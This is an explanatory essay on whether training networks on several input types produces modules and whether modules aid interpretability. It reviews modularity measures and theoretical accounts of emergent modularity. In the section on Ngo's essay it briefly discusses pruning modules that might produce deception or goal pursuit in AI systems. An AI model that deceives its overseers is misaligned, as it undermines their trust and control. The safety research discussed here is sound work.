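# Does training on several kinds of input make neural networks modular, and does that make them easier to understand?

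## The claim and the background it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with random values for these numbers and changes them a little at a time until the network does well on a set of examples. Engineers can read every weight in the finished network, but that alone is not enough to understand how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability research tries to find this out.

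Many recent networks are multimodal, which means they accept more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images and audio. The argument that this makes them easier to understand has two steps. The first is that training on several modalities gives a network varied work and so produces modules, which are parts that each do an identifiable job and depend little on the other parts. The second is that modules make the network easier to understand, because researchers can study them separately.

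Either step could be true without the other. A text-only network might form modules because it has to do both arithmetic and translation, in which case the second step could be true and the first irrelevant. Or a network might split neatly into an image part and a text part, each as hard to understand as the undivided network would have been. The steps also need different evidence. The first is a causal claim, so testing it properly requires a comparison with a similar network trained on one modality. Testing the second requires some measure of understanding, such as whether researchers can predict the effects of altering one part.

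### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. In Gemma 4, a family of openly released models, that list has 262,000 entries (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The model then converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Gemma 4 12B, which has 12 billion parameters, each vector holds 3,840 numbers and passes through 48 layers (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026). After the last layer, the model computes how likely each token in the fixed list is to come next.

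A layer has two stages. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much every token should draw on the others, then mixes their contents in that proportion. When a model generates text, a token can draw only on those before it. The second stage is a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. Each of its units, called neurons, computes one number from the vector, its activation, which determines how strongly the neuron contributes to the output. Both stages add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it, so later layers can still use what an early layer computed.

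A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router, a small trained component, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In the models that Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained for *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, the router activates 8 of 256 experts. The name can mislead, because designers normally fix the number of experts and training determines which tokens each one receives.

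In a standard transformer, all tokens pass through the same weights unless the model uses routing. The design does not reserve any head or neuron for a particular subject or kind of input. If modules exist, they might be groups of neurons, sets of heads, runs of layers or something less tidy, and formal measures of modularity differ in which of these they count.

### How images get into a language model

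A photograph has no words to look up in a list, so designers usually turn it into vectors with a separate encoder. In the standard design, as Harwath and colleagues describe it, developers train one network on images and another on text, join them with a small connector, and then adapt the combination with further training. A common encoder is CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, has an image encoder of 550 million parameters, and Google DeepMind froze the encoder's weights while training the language model.

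A second approach is to train on images and text together from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines "native multimodal pre-training" as training a single model from scratch on interleaved data, so that the modalities share parameters throughout and do not have to be aligned afterwards. That paper's version also has no separate encoder, but a model can be trained on both modalities from the start and still have one. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model whose developers trained an image encoder from scratch alongside the language model.

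The third approach, used by Gemma 4 12B, drops the encoder. The model cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, or 6,912 numbers each (three colour values per pixel), and a single matrix multiplication turns each patch into a vector the same length as a text token's. Sound gets even less preparation, as the model cuts it into 40-millisecond slices of 640 numbers each and projects them directly into the same space. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains that the main language model then does the visual processing that an encoder would otherwise do.

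Brown and colleagues separate three things that an ordinary encoder combines: prior training on images, parameters that only image tokens use, and the placement of those parameters before image and text can interact. They also built a fourth design, with image-only parameters inside the shared layers. An added column in the table shows where a division between image and text processing would come from in each case.

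| Design | Trained on images beforehand | Has image-only parameters | They act before image and text meet | Source of the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Designers |
| Encoder trained jointly from scratch | No | Yes | Yes | Designers |
| Image-only parameters in the shared layers | No | Yes | No | Designers |
| Encoder-free | No | No | No | Training, if a division appears |

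Developers have not settled which design is best. Chen and colleagues found that encoder-free models made more errors than encoder-based ones when predicting text that accompanies images, at every training budget they measured, but that the gap narrowed with scale. When extrapolated, their fitted curves cross at roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, a modest budget by current standards. Brown and colleagues trained models with budgets of up to 2.9 × 10²² operations and still found encoder-free models behind on questions about images. Enlarging an encoder-free model by the encoder's parameter count did not close the gap. The two results may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues' crossing point is an average over topics, and they expect it to come much later for captions and for reading text in pictures. Brown and colleagues found their largest gap on reading text and charts.

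A model that accepts images may also make little use of them. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports a test on small encoder-free models with images of documents. During training, the models' prediction error fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (a unit of information). Replacing the document with a uniform image never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats, so most of the improvement had come from learning language. Failing to find an image module in such a model would be weak evidence against the first step of the claim, because the model had hardly begun to depend on images.

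### Built-in and emergent modularity

The last column of the table shows whether modularity is built-in or emergent, which matters for much of the evidence. Built-in modularity is separation that designers put into the architecture, while emergent modularity is separation that arises during training without being designed.

Some models process images in a separate encoder. If a researcher disables the encoder, the model can no longer answer questions about pictures, but its answers to written questions stay exactly the same. The architecture guarantees this result before training begins, because text tokens never pass through the encoder. The result therefore doesn't show whether training on several modalities causes a network to divide into modules.

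Such a model can still be informative if researchers study the layers that image and text tokens share, because any separation there is not part of the design. But the cause of such a separation is hard to determine. Another network has already processed the image vectors, and the language model may have trained on text alone for a long time before it received any. Image and text tokens might then follow different routes simply because they come from different sources or were introduced at different times. An encoder-free model trained from scratch on all its modalities removes most of these complications, which is why models like Gemma 4 12B matter so much here. Such a model still has to be compared with another, because a division inside one multimodal network does not establish that the mixture of modalities produced it.

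Mixtures of experts fall between the two categories. Designers build in the boundaries between experts, but if some experts end up receiving mostly image tokens, that specialisation is emergent, unless the designers reserved those experts for images.

### Ngo's argument about modules and safety

Much of the interest in emergent modules comes from AI safety. Richard Ngo, a researcher in that field, made the case for studying them in an essay that draws on neuroscience. He argues that brains and artificial networks have enough in common that knowledge of one is a reasonable starting point for thinking about the other. Neuroscientists have linked language, memory consolidation and emotional responses to particular regions of the brain. Knowing where a skill is located makes it much easier to study, though it does not explain how the skill works. If large networks also develop regions with distinct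 functions, interpretability researchers could start by identifying what each region does.

Ngo calls a network modular in this sense only if its weights form groups and each group corresponds to a particular job. For the structural condition, he borrows a definition from Filan and colleagues (2021), who call a network modular to the extent that it divides into sets of neurons with strong connections inside each set and weak connections between sets. Unlike the philosopher Jerry Fodor in his account of the mind, Ngo does not require a module to keep its information sealed off from the rest of the system.

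A network can meet one of these conditions without the other. A tightly connected group of neurons may do nothing that a person could name, and a recognisable skill may be spread across the whole network. Ngo finds the idea that structure and function match appealing and intuitive, but he treats it as a hypothesis and calls the evidence mixed. He cites as support the effects of brain injuries in humans and animals, and work on artificial networks by Olah and colleagues (2020), who found small groups of neurons that compute things people can recognise. But they also found single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

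If modules do match skills, Ngo thinks researchers could make networks safer by finding the modules responsible for deception, or for pursuing goals, and setting their weights to zero. He calls this module pruning. The network would also lose some useful abilities, so developers would train it further, hoping that those return and the unwanted ones do not. He gives the example of a model that picks up offensive language from internet text, because nobody can clean so much text completely. Developers might find the small clusters of neurons that encode this language, delete them, and continue training on a smaller, cleaner collection. Ngo also raises the possibility of deliberately teaching a system to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour collects in a module that developers can remove. He describes these proposals as speculative, and is very unsure whether advanced systems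 will have modules that match the skills people care about.

Ngo mentions the human visual system as an example of a large module, but his argument would apply equally to a network that only reads text. It belongs to the second step of the claim. Module pruning needs modules organised around functions such as planning or deceiving, which a division by modality would not provide. If a network separated images from text, developers could remove its ability to process images, but whatever produced deceptive answers might remain in the other part. *Introduction*, an essay from a project at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, has a similar aim. It discusses which features of evolution and of machine learning favour modularity, and whether developers could use them to make an artificial agent hold its goals in a separate submodule, where people could modify them more easily.

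Commenters on Ngo's essay questioned the comparison with brains. One pointed out that researchers can read every parameter of an artificial network and calculate the effect of changing it, which they cannot do with a brain, so the two may call for quite different methods. Another objected that signals between distant neurons in a brain take more resources and time than signals between neighbours, which could favour clusters of neurons that connect mostly to each other. Standard artificial networks lack this pressure because distance between neurons plays no role in them, and their layers are often fully connected.

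The objection is serious for anyone who infers modules in networks from modules in brains. But it removes only one plausible cause of modularity, and others may remain. Another commenter observed that modularity seems common in large systems shaped by many small improvements, including brains and trained networks. The comparison with brains doesn't settle whether a mixture of modalities is one of the remaining causes.

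### The forum exchange on Gemini

The idea that multimodal training might help interpretability came up in an online discussion of Gemini, Google's family of multimodal models, before its release. The opening post, *Gemini will bring the next big timeline update*, was about capabilities. It argued that attaching CLIP to a language model gives the model "eyes" but no visual understanding, since CLIP can represent only what people commonly put in captions. It also argued that training one network on everything at once should let it learn new problem-solving circuits from the new modalities.

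One commenter expected multimodal systems to be much less interpretable than models that handle only language. A second did not find this obvious, and suggested that multimodal training might lead a network to form more explicit representations and to use abstract concepts at the level at which humans think. The second commenter's example was the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a cell in a human brain that responds to the actress across different kinds of input. A third mentioned that researchers had found comparable neurons in CLIP, which OpenAI describes as generalising "across the literal and the iconic".

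Both predictions were conjectures. The pessimist gave no reason, and the optimist offered an analogy and, with the third participant's help, one model. The optimistic argument also differs from the two-step claim. A neuron that responds to both a person's photograph and her printed name combines modalities, whereas separate image and text modules would keep them apart. A network could become easier to understand because its concepts are shared between modalities, without being divided into modules.

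The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Google's Gemini paper called the models "multimodal from the beginning" but described their architecture in only four short paragraphs. That was far too little for outsiders to tell how the networks handled images and text internally.

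## What counts as a module and how one is found

Most tests for modules measure only one of the two defining properties well, either an identifiable job or independence from other parts. Some researchers look for groups of neurons with strong connections to each other, some for neurons that behave alike, and some for neurons active during only one job. The strongest evidence comes from damaging a part and seeing which abilities the network loses. These tests can give different results for the same network, so a claim that a model is modular means little unless we know which test the model passed.

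### Clusters in the weights

The simplest approach ignores what the network does and looks only at its wiring. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned trained networks into graphs. Each neuron became a point, and each connection between neurons in adjacent layers became a line with a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight. An algorithm then divided the neurons into k groups, X₁ to Xₖ, looking for a division with a low normalised cut:

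n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the connections that lead out of group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total strength of each neuron's connections, summed over the neurons in the group, so connections inside the group count twice. If a group has a volume of 10 and the connections leading out of it have a total strength of 2, it contributes 0.2 to the sum. Dividing the sum by k gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses a boundary, so a low cut means the groups are well separated.

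A network could have a low cut just because most of its weights are close to zero. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. In one experiment they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, removed 90% of the weights, and divided the neurons into ten groups. They trained ten of these networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Those ten networks had an average cut of 6.69, compared with 7.42 for their shuffled copies, and each had a lower cut than all 320 of its own copies.

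The clusters are therefore real but far from isolated. Dividing the cuts by ten shows that about 67% of the connection strength still crossed a boundary, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. Six published networks that classify photographs also had lower cuts than nearly all of their shuffled copies.

The result depends on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues split each network into two groups, none of the networks was significantly more clustered than its shuffles. A split between image and text processing would also be a division into two, but these networks saw only images, so they had no such split. Filan and colleagues came closer to that case when they trained networks on pairs of pictures placed side by side. In one version, the pictures came from random classes and the network had to give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers, so it could process each half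 separately before combining the results. Networks trained this way were more clustered, relative to their shuffles, than networks trained on pairs from the same class, but their raw cuts were no lower.

The normalised cut uses no data, so it cannot identify what a cluster does. It can also be misleadingly low. Some networks had cuts near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and the researchers retrained those networks. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters have particular functions. They switched off a cluster's neurons in one layer and compared the loss of performance with the loss from switching off random groups of the same size in that layer. Unusually important clusters were more common than chance would predict, but clusters were not always more important than random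 groups on average. A cluster in the weights is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for a module, but it is not enough to show that one exists.

### Units that respond alike or act alike

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) defined a module as a group of units (their word for neurons) with similar functions. The hard part was deciding what "similar" means. Their upstream measures compare how units respond to inputs. Two units count as similar if their activity rises and falls together across many examples, or if the same small changes to an input affect both. Their downstream measures compare how units influence the output. One is based on whether changing either unit moves the output in the same way, and another on whether the way changing one unit affects the network's error depends on the other's activity.

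For each measure, the researchers grouped the units of a layer to maximise a score called Q, the similarity within groups minus the similarity expected by chance. They did this for 249 small networks that classify digits, with 64 units in each hidden layer. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. This disagreement was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

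The choice between upstream and downstream measures matters for any search for an image module. Suppose one group of units responds to the colours in a picture, another responds to colour words in a question, and both make the model more likely to answer "red". An upstream measure would separate the two groups by modality, while a downstream measure might put them together, and both groupings would be valid.

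Lange and colleagues also found that a network can have a high Q without its groups of units doing different jobs. Dropout raised Q more than any other training method they tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off during training. The researchers note that this is far from what people normally mean by a module, and that it may explain why dropout also produced stronger clusters in the weights. They also say it is unclear whether recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution.

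### Selective activity

Clustering can show that units belong together without showing what they do. Measuring selectivity links a unit to a specific task. A researcher records the unit's activity while the network performs two tasks, and calls the unit selective if its activity is much higher, or varies much more, during one of them. Counting how many image tokens a router sends to each expert gives the same kind of evidence.

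One common measure for a pair of tasks is fractional task variance, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019:

FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

Var_A is the variance of the unit's activity across examples of task A. A unit scores 1 if it varies only during task A, −1 if it varies only during task B, and 0 if it varies equally during both.

A selective unit may still contribute nothing. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained ten recurrent networks, which process their input one time step at a time and carry an internal state forward. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which of the two to report. The researchers then found the single direction in the network's activity that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for colour. These directions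 accounted for about 77% and 76% of the variation, respectively. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percent, so the network could do the task almost as well without that particular copy of the information.

The opposite error is also possible, because a job can depend on neurons that show no preference for it.

### Lesions and double dissociation

A lesion directly tests whether a skill depends on a particular part of the network. The researcher disables that part, for example by setting its activity to zero, and measures performance again. If disabling part A ruins the network's answers about charts but spares its answers about written text, part A might be a chart module. But reading charts might also be the more fragile skill, which almost any damage would ruin first. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries. To rule out a difference in fragility,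 they looked for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area harms one skill and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse.

Saha and colleagues turn this into a number, the double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁sel, Δ₂sel) − max(Δ₁col, Δ₂col), 0 )

Each of the two Δsel terms is the drop in accuracy on the task that the disabled part is supposed to serve, and each of the two Δcol terms is the collateral drop on the other task. The index is the smaller Δsel minus the larger Δcol, so a selective lesion of one part cannot make up for an unselective lesion of the other.

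For example, the intact motion and colour networks answered 87.2% of trials correctly on both tasks. Disabling a motion subspace (a set of directions in the network's activity, which need not line up with individual neurons) lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Disabling a colour subspace lowered accuracy to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The wanted drops were 36.4 and 31.4 points and the collateral drops were 3.6 and 2.6, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would be right half the time, so the index would reach only about 0.37 even if each lesion reduced the network to guessing on its target task and left the other task untouched. Index values from different tasks are therefore hard to compare.

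Lesions can also miss what a part does. If a network holds two copies of the same machinery, as the dropout result suggests some do, disabling one may change nothing. The result also depends on which values replace the disabled part's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists zeros, average values, random values and values from other inputs, each of which disturbs the network differently.

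A double dissociation can also miss a module that several tasks share. Two of the tasks that Saha and colleagues studied involve reporting the stronger of two stimuli, but one adds a delay between the stimuli and so also requires memory. If a network used the same distinct part to compare stimuli in both tasks, disabling that part would harm both, and the index would stay near zero, as it did for this pair. A low score therefore shows that two tasks don't rely on separate parts of the network, but it doesn't rule out modules.

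### Activation patching

Activation patching is a more delicate intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a network's activations during one run with stored activations from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum sentence, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If it stays at "Rome", the model got the information from somewhere else.

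Researchers normally repeat this over many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. They can use the results to look for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to perform a task, and then measure how much the circuits for two tasks overlap. A patch can show which information an activation carries, which a lesion cannot do because it only removes information.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the method can lead to different conclusions about the same model, depending on how researchers alter the input and measure the change in output. It also found tentative evidence that some alterations make a model behave abnormally. Patching in a real activation from a closely matched prompt reduces that risk.

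### Comparing sets of activations

Researchers often want to know how similar two layers are, or how similarly one layer treats pictures and their captions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a widely used score for this. Let X hold the activations of one set of units on a list of examples, with one row for each example, and let Y hold the activations of another set on the same list. After shifting every column so that it averages zero, the simplest version of the score, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives it, is

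CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to read it. Each set of activations yields a table of how similar every example is to every other example. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. A score of 1 means that they match up to a scale factor.

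CKA does not change when the activations are rotated or all multiplied by the same number, but it changes under linear maps that stretch some directions more than others. Much of its popularity comes from an early success, described in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), in identifying corresponding layers in networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Several older measures had failed at this.

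The score is evidence only that representations are similar. A high CKA between image and caption activations means that pictures with similar activations tend to have captions with similar activations. This could happen because the same components process both, or because separate components have learned the same relations. A low score is also ambiguous, because CKA depends on the sizes of the distances between examples as well as their order. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can rank all these distances in the same order and still fail a CKA threshold. Lange and colleagues considered defining modules as sets of neurons with dissimilar representations, but dropped the idea because scores of this type depend heavily on how many neurons each set contains.

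### Separation by neurons, by rotation and by a linear map

Most of these tests, as researchers usually apply them, assume that a module would be a set of neurons. That assumption can hide a separation that is plainly there. Suppose a layer has to store two numbers, an image quantity v = 4 and a text quantity t = 2, and that it stores them in two neurons as

h₁ = (v + t)/√2 ≈ 4.24 and h₂ = (v − t)/√2 ≈ 1.41

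Later layers recover the quantities by computing v = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and t = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Setting h₁ to zero changes the readouts to 1 and −1, and setting h₂ to zero instead makes both readouts 3. Both quantities are wrong in each case, so someone who lesioned neurons would conclude that the layer does not separate images from text.

But if the researcher turns the axes by 45 degrees, v lies along one new axis and t along the other (with its sign reversed, which makes no difference). Removing the first axis gives readouts of 0 and 2, and removing the second gives 4 and 0. The network is the same, and only the directions the researcher removes have changed. CKA would give the mixed and unmixed versions a similarity of exactly 1, since they differ only by a rotation and a sign.

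A rotation is not always enough. If the neurons had stored h₁ = v + t and h₂ = t, then v and t would lie along directions 45 degrees apart, and no rotation could put them on perpendicular axes. The linear map z₁ = h₁ − h₂, z₂ = h₂ would separate them.

Saha and colleagues build a hierarchy on this idea, in which each level includes the one before it. At the first level, distinct computations occupy separate sets of neurons. At the second, a rotation of the activity separates them. At the third, an invertible linear map separates them, provided its condition number (the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest) is bounded. At every level, the researchers divide the transformed activity into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. They train the map so that a simple readout from the first part can produce the right answers for A, and a simple readout from the second can do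 so for B. To perform the lesion, they apply the map at every time step, set one part to zero, reverse the map and let the network continue.

They used this method on recurrent networks with 256 units that had learned 11 tasks, testing it on two tasks that share no computational requirements. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is always positive and has no upper limit. Others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues had concluded in 2019 that tanh networks lack modular structure. Selectivity seemed to support this conclusion, since 74% of units in softplus networks were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in tanh networks.

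The table shows the double dissociation index for both kinds of network, along with the motion and colour networks, which also used tanh.

| Separation by | Two unrelated tasks, softplus | Two unrelated tasks, tanh | Motion and colour, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | Near 0 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 | Near 0 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

In the tanh networks, disabling the units most selective for one task harmed the other task so much that the index was zero. Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. After a rotation, the same networks showed a clear double dissociation. The motion and colour networks needed the more flexible map. Failing to find image neurons in a multimodal model is therefore weak evidence that the model mixes images and text, because the two may be separated along directions that don't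 match individual neurons.

Saha and colleagues also studied ordinary image models and text models. For images, they tried to separate content (what a picture shows) from style (how the artist painted it). In one image model, Swin-Base, they looked up each picture's nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its style. The count was 1.1 times as high in the style subspace as in the content subspace when they divided the layer by neurons, 7.2 times as high after a rotation and 16.1 times as high after a linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other image models showed the same order, though in the ResNet family style stayed hard to find at every level. GPT-2 XL, a text model, gave a similar result for grammar and meaning.

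The paper's abstract describes these separations as dissociations under ablation, but the evidence for them comes from looking up neighbours. The researchers did not test whether removing the content subspace stops the model from recognising objects, and they list this as a next step. Their image and text results are therefore evidence of selective activity, and only the recurrent networks provide double dissociations.

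### Could the learned map create the separation?

A flexible enough map might produce a dissociation that reflects the map more than the network. Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this. For each motion and colour network, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the learned map but in random directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps in the same comparison. Maps trained on shuffled answers reached 0.010. In the 11-task networks, the index for pairs of tasks with shared computations never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. When they shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base, the separation disappeared.

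So flexibility alone does not produce the effect. The reported values may still be somewhat too high, because during training the researchers regularly scored each map on an approximation of the dissociation index and kept the best version. The value of 0.47 for tanh networks also matches the highest result over all the subspace sizes and stretch limits they tried, so it is a best case. But they measured the final accuracies on new trials, so the map could not simply have memorised its training examples.

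If a layer stores two quantities along different directions, an invertible linear map can always separate them, however close the directions are, as long as it can stretch the space enough. The third level is therefore a meaningful requirement only if stretching is limited. In some of the image experiments, the map's condition number, which measures how unevenly it stretches the space, reached about 10,000. At that point, passing the test shows little more than that the layer stores two distinguishable pieces of information.

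The lesions show that the network relies on both subspaces, which a readout could not show, but they do not establish that separate mechanisms process them. Removing the motion subspace at every time step may only deprive the network of evidence about motion, while a single shared mechanism turns the remaining evidence into a decision. This reading is consistent with what happened when Saha and colleagues disabled the remainder, the part assigned to neither task: accuracy fell by about 15 points on both tasks. The same ambiguity would arise in a multimodal model. If removing an image subspace stopped the model from answering questions about pictures, the subspace might contain the mechanism that processes images, or it might only carry image information to a mechanism that also processes text.

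## Why several kinds of input might split a network

A layer can mix a value computed from an image and a value computed from text across the same two neurons without losing either, as long as the next layer can separate them. Training that only reduces errors therefore doesn't favour networks that keep images and text apart. If several kinds of input do split a network, something besides accuracy must be responsible. Researchers have looked for this other cause using mathematical theory and networks small enough to analyse completely.

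### Which combinations the data contain

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out when the most efficient way to store several variables gives each variable its own neurons. They call the variables sources, and they call a representation modular if each neuron's activity depends on at most one source. By this strict definition, a layer that stores each source along its own direction is still not modular if those directions share neurons.

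Their theory describes a linear autoencoder, a simple network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it. The activities of its units are z = W_in s + b_in, where s holds the sources, and a second linear map must recover s from z exactly. No activity may be negative, because brain cells cannot have negative firing rates. Many networks meet these requirements, and the theory's solution is the one with the lowest energy, which is the average of ‖z‖² plus a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights.

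When neurons can't have negative activity, mixing two quantities across neurons can require more activity than storing them separately. Suppose an image quantity v and a text quantity t vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Two separate neurons can store them as v + 1 and t + 1, where the added 1 keeps the activity from falling below zero. The neurons' average squared activities add up to about 2.67. Two mixed neurons could store (v + t)/√2 + √2 and (v − t)/√2 + √2, for a total of about 4.67. They need the larger constant because v and t sometimes reach their extremes together. If the data never contained some of those extreme combinations, the mixed neurons could use smaller constants, and their total might fall below that of the separate neurons.

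To state the exact condition, subtract the average from each source, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Call the result s̄. The optimal representation is modular if and only if, for every set of weights w,

(minᵢ w·s̄⁽ⁱ⁾)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ minᵢ s̄ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)²

Here i runs over the examples and the angle brackets denote an average. The first term on the left is the squared constant that a mixed neuron with weights w would need, and the second accounts for correlations between sources. The right side adds up the squared constants that separate neurons would need. The test only concerns weights that combine at least two sources, since the two sides are equal when only one weight is non-zero. If any such combination violates the inequality, the best representation is at least partly mixed. λ does not appear in the inequality, so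 the answer does not depend on how heavily the weights are penalized.

If every combination of the sources' extreme values occurs somewhere in the data, the optimal representation is modular, even if the sources are correlated.

For an image and its caption, let v be 1 if the image shows a dog and −1 if it does not, and let t be 1 if the caption mentions a dog and −1 if it does not. Suppose 45% of pairs have a dog in both, 45% in neither, 5% only in the image and 5% only in the caption. The correlation between v and t is then 0.8. With weights of 1 and −1, the left side of the inequality is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the right side is 2. The inequality also holds for every other combination of weights, so the most efficient representation keeps image and caption separate despite their strong correlation.

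Now suppose that in 10% of pairs the caption leaves out a dog that is in the picture, and that captions never mention a dog that isn't there. With the same weights, the left side of the inequality falls to −1.58 and the right side is 1.62, so the best representation mixes picture and caption. The neuron that breaks the inequality responds only to a dog that the caption leaves out. Its activity is zero whenever picture and caption agree, so it adds very little to the total activity.

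Real captions leave out a lot but seldom mention things that aren't in the image, so under this condition a network will probably mix facts that both modalities express. It should separate the grain of a photograph from the spelling of a word more easily, because the two can occur in any combination. A few wrong captions may not be enough to make the network separate the shared facts. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset with all four corners, one of which made up only 1% of the examples. When they penalised reconstruction errors heavily, the network separated the sources. With a lower penalty, it stopped reproducing the rare examples accurately and mixed the sources.

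The pattern also held in networks that the proofs do not cover. In one experiment, a nonlinear network saw images with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. Training kept activities non-negative and penalised both activity and weights. When region and position varied independently, different hidden neurons represented them, but only with these constraints. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the data caused much more mixing than adding an equivalent amount of correlation while keeping all the extremes.

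In another experiment, they trained recurrent networks to track three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron came to encode one object. An observer who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons for the third encoded a mix of those two, because they carried some information about both. Anyone looking for image neurons could make the same mistake, because a neuron that seems to respond to pictures and words might encode a third variable that correlates with both.

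### Noise that grows with activity

Adding noise to the neurons can separate sources, much as an energy cost can. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) found this effect in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. Their network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and four outputs. Each output was a different nonlinear function of just one input. The network could use four channels with no connections between them, or it could mix the inputs early and undo the mixing later. The researchers note that many more solutions are mixed than modular.

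During training, the researchers added random noise to each neuron, with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity. With α = 0 the noise is additive, meaning it is equally strong in quiet and active neurons. With α = 1 it resembles the noise in real brain cells, and with α = 2 its typical size is proportional to the activity. They then looked for groups of neurons that drew on the same inputs, and found four clear groups with α = 1 and α = 2, but not with additive noise or no noise.

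The reason is clearest in a network with one hidden layer. Noise in the hidden neurons raises the expected squared error by

ΔL = σ² Σⱼₖ Wⱼₖ² |hₖ|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise and Wⱼₖ is the weight from hidden neuron k to output j. With α = 0 the activities drop out, and what remains is the sum of the squared weights. This is the quantity that weight decay, a common training method that shrinks weights, also penalises. Rotating the activity does not change that sum, so mixing costs nothing extra. In the earlier example with v and t, additive noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.02 to the error whether the neurons are mixed or separate. With α = 2, it adds about 0.027 for separate neurons and 0.047 for mixed ones.

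Qian and colleagues turned this into a penalty that has much the same effect without any noise. For a network with many layers, they add to the training loss

L_WA = Σ_ℓ Σⱼₖ (W_ℓ,ⱼₖ)² |h_ℓ,ₖ|^α

which charges each neuron for its activity in proportion to the squares of its outgoing weights. The equivalence is approximate, because the formula counts only the error that noise in one layer causes in the next. Still, networks trained with this penalty and no noise became modular. A plain penalty on activity also produced modules but left some neurons permanently inactive. Weight decay alone produced none.

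Dropout did produce them. Switching a neuron off with probability p amounts to adding noise with a mean square of p·h², so dropout behaves like the α = 2 case. This may explain why Filan and colleagues found stronger weight clusters in networks trained with dropout. The near-copies that Lange and colleagues saw are another possible explanation.

The activation function mattered too. Modules formed most clearly with functions that keep rising as their input grows, and much less clearly with tanh, which levels off. But Qian and colleagues measured how individual neurons connect, and a network that fails this test may still separate its tasks along other directions. Saha and colleagues' tanh networks also looked unmodular when examined neuron by neuron, but showed a double dissociation after a rotation.

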